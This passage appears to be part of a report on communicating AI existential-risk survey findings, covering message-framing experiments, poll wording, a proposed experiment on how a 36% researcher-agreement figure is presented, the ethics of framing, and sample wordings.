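*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the strongest experiments on this question. The three experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

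The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings on a ten-point scale in the third experiment rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes what AI could do with what it will do.

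Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every group in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

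A headline about worried researchers might therefore make AI seem more dangerous without making readers care less about misinformation. But Hoes and Gilardi did not vary how many experts were said to hold a view. To learn whether the share matters, an experimenter would have to describe the same danger to all readers and change only the share of researchers said to fear it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people heard Nate Soares argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and then discuss it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

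Most participants (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average increase was largest, at 12 percentage points, among people who knew only a little about the topic. There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a danger may feel pressure to report a higher number.

The audience was also unusual in that its median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Hearing the researchers' figure could have reassured many of these people, though it might alarm someone who had never considered the danger.

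Field also tested how arguments about AI safety change people's views, but the participants were themselves AI experts.

The table shows who ran each of the main tests and whether anyone answered without seeing a message.

| Test | Who ran it | Was there a group without a message? |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | A polling company | Yes, one group saw only the short question |
| Wilson | A campaigner for public outreach on AI risk | No |
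| Engagious | A research company testing scripts for and against safety rules | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Two university researchers | Yes, one group saw no headlines |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The speaker and the moderator of the event | No |

A test without a control group can make almost any message look effective, and people who wanted the public to take AI risk more seriously ran three of the four tests that lacked one. Their motive doesn't make their results wrong, and Trippenbach and colleagues reported that the message many safety campaigners care about most had failed.

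### How polls can differ

Opinion polls on AI give very different impressions depending on the question. In early 2023, several organisations asked Americans about similar subjects. The Monmouth University figures come from Rethink Priorities, which compared them with its own.

| Subject | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects (Rethink Priorities) |
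| Extinction caused by AI | 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, with no time limit (YouGov) | 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten (Rethink Priorities) |
| Benefits | 9% expected more good than harm (Monmouth) | 48% expected more good than harm (Rethink Priorities) |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | 55% were in favour (Monmouth) | 70% were in favour (Rethink Priorities) |

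Some of these gaps are easy to explain. People can say extinction concerns them when a pollster brings it up, but hardly think about it in daily life. An event is less likely to happen within a set period than at any time. On benefits, Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile.

The two organisations asked very similar questions about a federal agency, but their results differed by 15 points. They polled different samples three months apart, so differences between polls can't all be due to wording.

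Naming a cause can also raise concern. When YouGov first asked people about the end of the human race in general, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned that AI would cause it and 66% that nuclear weapons would. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end. In 2023, AI researchers gave similarly inconsistent answers about losing control of AI.

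Agreement with the same statement varies between groups. Many AI scientists signed a 2023 statement that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the surveyed audience before the 2026 talk. People who disagree may still fear extinction from AI but object to ranking it with nuclear war.

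### Public opinion in autumn 2026

Most of these tests predate the public warnings of 2026, such as the September warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. In an American poll that The Express Tribune reported that month, about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In 2023, 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely, but the questions differed, so the two figures don't show how much opinion changed.

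Most participants in the Engagious focus groups had never heard of the incident with the OpenAI model, and many were horrified when they learned of it. Participants also supported specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Citing a higher share of worried researchers might do little to increase support for such rules, since people who don't share the worry already accept them.

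The warnings could still have changed what people think researchers believe. Someone who has read about alarmed staff at AI companies may now expect most researchers to be worried, so a message that increased concern in an earlier test could reduce it today.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of the American public considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, but only 9% said they held that view. People may have overestimated others' fear, or some may have been unwilling to admit their own. A similar poll about AI researchers would show whether a figure such as 36% is higher or lower than most readers expect.

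### The missing experiment

To test the wording of the share, researchers could give everyone the same true result and change only how they describe it. The 2022 NLP survey is suitable because everyone who took a side either agreed or disagreed. Each participant would read one of these sentences:

1. "In a 2022 survey, 36% of the language-technology researchers who took a side agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war."
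2. The same sentence with "64%" and "disagreed".
3. The same sentence with "about one in three".
4. The same sentence with "many".

Comparing the first two sentences would show how the choice of group to count affects readers. Comparing the first with the third would test the number format, although "one in three" is also slightly less than 36%. The fourth would show what readers imagine when they get no number.

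Half of the people who read each sentence would also read a caveat: "Only about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to cover took part, and they may be more or less worried than the rest." That makes eight groups, and a ninth would read about an unrelated survey to show what people think without any message.

Everyone in the first eight groups would then answer four questions without being able to look back:

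- What percentage of the researchers who took a side agreed with the statement?
- What percentage of all language-technology researchers do you think would agree with it?
- How worried are you that AI will cause a catastrophe, from 1 to 7?
- How much do you trust the survey, from 1 to 7?

The ninth group would skip the questions about the survey. Asking separately about the survey and about all researchers would show whether readers had forgotten the figure or didn't believe it. A reader might correctly remember 36% but guess, because of the caveat, that only 20% of all researchers agree. Half of the participants should instead be asked what percentage disagreed, because asking about those who agreed also draws attention to one side.

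A random half of the participants should guess the share of worried researchers before reading anything, so that the team can analyse people who guess below 36% separately from those who guess above it. The other half should not guess, in case guessing affects what people remember.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

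*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. For a difference of 0.1, the result is about 1,570 people in each group.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People in each group | People in all eight groups |
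|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 390 | About 3,140 |
| 0.1 | About 1,570 | About 12,560 |
| 0.05 | About 6,280 | About 50,240 |

With the ninth group, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 14,130 people in total. If the researchers only want to compare the four sentences, they can combine the groups with and without the caveat, so 785 people in each of the eight groups would be enough. They would need far more people, about 3,140 in each of the four groups involved, to detect whether the caveat changes the difference between two sentences by 0.1.

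Testing many comparisons also increases the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. The researchers should therefore decide in advance to compare only the first sentence with each of the other three. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across these three comparisons would raise the number of people needed per group from 1,570 to about 2,090.

A target of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is reasonable for what people remember and how much they think experts agree, but it may be too large for concern. In the 27-country climate experiment, reading a consensus message instead of a control text raised worry by only 0.05 standard deviations, and changing a few words would probably do less. An experiment with 1,570 people in each group would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. If it found no effect on concern, the researchers should report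 how large an effect they could have missed.

The missing experiment could be affordable. Wilson paid 80 participants about $1.57 each for a survey of roughly three minutes, and at that rate 12,560 people would cost about $20,000. By comparison, Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for experiments with eight versions per study, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people. Hoes and Gilardi have already run AI message experiments with almost as many participants as the missing experiment would need.

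## Is there a neutral way to state the share?

An experiment could measure how readers react to "36% agreed" and "64% disagreed", but it couldn't show which one a journalist should print. Some people think a writer can report the share neutrally by including enough detail. Others think every wording sways readers one way or the other, so a writer should aim to leave readers with true beliefs. On a more permissive view, writers may stress one side when they know readers misjudge it.

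### Neutrality through detail

In "Five rules for evidence communication" (2020), Michael Blastland and colleagues ask experts to inform people rather than persuade them, to offer balance but not false balance, to disclose uncertainties, to state how good the evidence is, and to correct misunderstandings in advance. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, wants people to make up their own minds, "informed by the evidence, not persuaded by the communicator".

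Under the rules, a report of the NLP survey would include both percentages, the statement that researchers judged, the number who answered, and a warning that "plausible" doesn't mean "probable".

Writers often fear that such details will weaken a message. Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?* describes the temptation to cut uncertainty for the sake of "clarity". Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested whether the details make readers trust a writer less. They rewrote official British texts in favour of COVID-19 vaccines and a new nuclear power plant to follow all five rules.

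Among 1,959 people who read about vaccines, trust in the information was about the same for the original text (5.28 on a seven-point scale) and the balanced rewrite (5.39). Among 1,034 people who read about nuclear power, trust was slightly higher for the balanced rewrite (4.92 against 4.70). In both experiments, the people who trusted the balanced version more were those who had doubts about the vaccines or the nuclear plant. Readers who think fears of AI are exaggerated might similarly trust a report more if it also gives the 64%.

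The balanced text on nuclear power left readers less supportive of the plant than the original did. That is a drawback only for a writer who wanted to win support. The added length is a problem for every writer, though. The vaccine text grew from 289 words to 542, and headlines have no room for extra words.

The rules also don't specify which percentage to put first, or which of a survey's many questions to put in the headline.

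### Is every wording a push?

Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), considers a patient who would accept an operation with a "90% chance of survival" but refuse one with a "10% chance of mortality". Giving both figures may not help, because the patient may cling to whichever comes first. A pie chart has the same problem, since someone may pay more attention to the red slice than to the blue one. By the same reasoning, neither "36% agreed and 64% disagreed" nor the reverse order is neutral.

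The choice of question matters more than the order. Besides the 2022 median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that respondents gave bad or extremely bad outcomes a 31% chance on average. And 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. These figures leave different impressions, and no rule of balance determines which one represents the survey.

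Readers also judge a number by who states it. Many people treated the extinction warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as a blunder or as fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, Axios reported.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* comes closest to defending the view that, if every wording pushes readers somewhere, writers can push as hard as they like. It argues that a doctor who can't avoid influencing a patient should steer the patient towards the treatment that best serves the patient's own goals. One objection compares the doctor to a passenger on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and takes the opportunity to push a rival for a job out of the door. The reply is that the comparison rules out only harmful pushes.

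The argument is harder to apply to journalism. A doctor can ask what the patient wants, and most patients want to live, but a journalist writes for thousands of strangers and doesn't know whether they would be better off more afraid of AI or less. Giving readers true beliefs is a safer aim, because almost any reader can use them, whatever their goals.

But readers may form several beliefs from a sentence about a survey: how many researchers agreed, how the evidence is divided, and how dangerous AI is. The journalist can check only some of these. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* describes how people get from the first belief to the second by treating a report that two sides disagree as a sign of how the evidence is split. The NLP survey can show that 36% of those who took a side agreed, but not that 36% of the evidence points to a catastrophe.

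A wording is best judged by whether people who have read it can give roughly the right share and say what the AI researchers agreed to. Asking readers is a way to test both. If the true share is close to 35%, a wording that leads readers to guess 35% is better than one that leads them to guess 60%, even if neither is neutral.

Chwang's remedy is to tell people about framing effects. A newspaper could add, "The same result means that 64% disagreed, and people often react differently to the two figures." Chwang cites a study in which framing effects on medical decisions disappeared when people first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* is much more doubtful that education works. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that many people don't think it's unreasonable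 to respond differently to equivalent descriptions, and that hearing the arguments barely changes their minds.

Few news stories have room to explain the psychology. Printing both figures takes less space, and it can help readers even if the result isn't neutral. *Against extensionality* argues that describing a matter in several ways can help people understand it and decide. Someone who reads "64% disagreed" after "36% agreed" has a reason to wonder what the 64% think.

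### Correcting a mistake that readers make

If a poll found that most people believe hardly any AI researchers fear a catastrophe, a writer might feel entitled to stress the 36%. A writer whose readers believed that nearly all researchers are terrified might stress the 64% instead. The rule about correcting misunderstandings gives some support to both choices.

Both the public and experts themselves can misjudge what experts think. Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers to guess what share of others in their field would agree with each of several statements. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that, roughly, larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. If specialists can be wrong by 30 percentage points about their own field's views, newspaper readers may well be further off.

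Without a poll on what the public thinks AI researchers believe, a writer who emphasizes one side may be correcting a mistake that readers haven't made. Readers also differ, so the same emphasis can help some and mislead others.

A writer can reduce this problem by stating the misconception they expect some readers to have: "Many people assume that hardly any researchers worry about this, but 36% of those who took a side found it plausible." Readers who never assumed so can then see why the sentence stresses the minority. Without that explanation, readers who notice the emphasis may suspect the writer of campaigning.

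Besley, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of Certain Types of Persuasion*, object to treating persuasion as the opposite of informing. They define persuasion research as the study of how communication choices affect what people think, feel and do. Persuasion can aim to make people consider experts' advice in light of their own interests and values, not only to make them accept it. Scientists rank getting people to consider their advice in this way among their top aims.

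A writer who wants readers to consider the researchers' worry has little reason to leave out the 64%, but one who wants readers to share the worry has a motive to do so. Emphasizing one figure therefore seems defensible when the writer has evidence of the mistake, says what it is, and still prints the other figure.

### Misleading with true statements

A writer who leaves out the 64% may say nothing false. Philosophers distinguish lying, which involves asserting something one believes to be false, from misleading, which is trying to create a false belief without such an assertion. For example, someone who knows that some of the 64% objected only to the comparison with nuclear war could write "most researchers disagreed", hoping readers will think most see no danger.

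Webber (2023) argues that an ideally honest person regards outright lies as generally worse than attempts to mislead. But in *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, 761 people judged ten matched pairs of cases and by and large considered lying and misleading equally wrong and about equally damaging to future trust. A journalist who defends a misleading sentence by pointing out that every word is true may therefore persuade few readers, even if some philosophers accept the defense.

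Readers draw inferences from which of two equivalent descriptions a writer chooses. If "36% are worried" suggests that the figure is surprisingly high, a writer who privately finds the figure low, and knows how readers will take the phrase, can mislead them with it. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* overlooks this when it argues that equivalent descriptions can't deceive, because each contains all the information in the other.

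People who take AI risk seriously have a good case against the sentence "most AI researchers are not worried". It doesn't account for respondents who thought the survey's statement too extreme, and it assumes that optimists aren't worried. In the NLP survey, 87% expected their field to have a good effect on the world, but 32% of those optimists also found a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues, who ran the survey, wrote that because the stakes are so high, concern among a substantial minority may warrant a deeper discussion.

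Sceptics can reasonably object that "a third of AI researchers fear catastrophe" sounds like an expert finding, when it is a count of opinions on a question that few of those researchers study. Michael and colleagues warn that the answers may reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because people may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to. They also say that a majority vote can't settle such issues. Some NLP researchers objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose how to build and use it.

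Both sentences claim more than the survey supports, but the one about researchers who are "not worried" is harder to correct. Writers can correct "a third of AI researchers fear catastrophe" by naming the group and replacing "fear" with "find plausible". The survey has no figure for researchers who aren't worried, so writers can only replace the other sentence with "most disagreed with the statement".

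### Five versions of the 36% result

The shortest version is a headline of eight words:

> AI catastrophe plausible, say 36% of surveyed researchers

A careful reader of the headline would conclude that a little over a third of some group, probably AI researchers, recently said that AI could cause a disaster. The headline leaves out the year, the field, the comparison with nuclear war and the researchers who disagreed. An editor could add any one of these by cutting something else. The vagueness of "plausible" is the hardest fault to fix, because explaining the word takes a separate sentence.

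A news alert has space for the year, the field and the other side:

> In a 2022 survey, about a third of language-technology researchers called an AI catastrophe plausible, but most disagreed.

Because the figures are rounded, "about a third" and "most" should remain fair without the words "who took a side". The reader now knows that this is a minority view from several years ago, but must still guess how bad a catastrophe the researchers had in mind. "Most disagreed" is the hardest part to fix, because it sounds as if most researchers consider AI safe.

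Two sentences can deal with that:

> In a 2022 survey, 36% of the language-technology researchers who took a side agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The other 64% disagreed, though some would have agreed with a milder statement.

The reader learns what the researchers judged, and that someone can disagree with it and still be worried. The word "though" tilts the second sentence towards concern, but leaving out the objection would tilt it the other way. The reader will also probably take the figures as the view of the whole field. A short clause is enough to add that few people answered, but not to explain how that affects the 36%.

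A short news item can say more about the limits of the survey:

> In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% of those who took a side agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. They did not say how likely they thought such a catastrophe was. About 5% of eligible researchers took part, and they may be more or less worried than the rest.

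A careful reader will treat 36% as a rough figure and won't mistake it for a probability. The item no longer mentions the people who wanted a milder statement. Its hardest fault to fix is that readers can't tell whether "more or less worried" means an error of two points or twenty. A range would help, but the writer would have to explain the assumption behind it.

A full paragraph can include nearly everything:

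In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, a team of academics asked language-technology researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed, some of them only weakly. The other 64% disagreed, including some who would have agreed to a milder statement. The team did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. In the same survey, 87% expected their field to have a good effect on the world. The 327 people counted were about 5% of those the team hoped to reach, and nobody knows whether the others would have answered differently.

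A careful reader would get an accurate picture of the survey but little idea of what researchers think today. The main drawback is a loss of emphasis, since someone who skims the paragraph may remember only one of its four percentages. The writer has also had to choose which other result to mention. The 87% makes the researchers sound hopeful. Michael and colleagues also found that 73% thought AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and using that figure instead would make the 36% sound more serious. Shortening the paragraph again makes this slant harder to correct, because it leaves room for only one other result.
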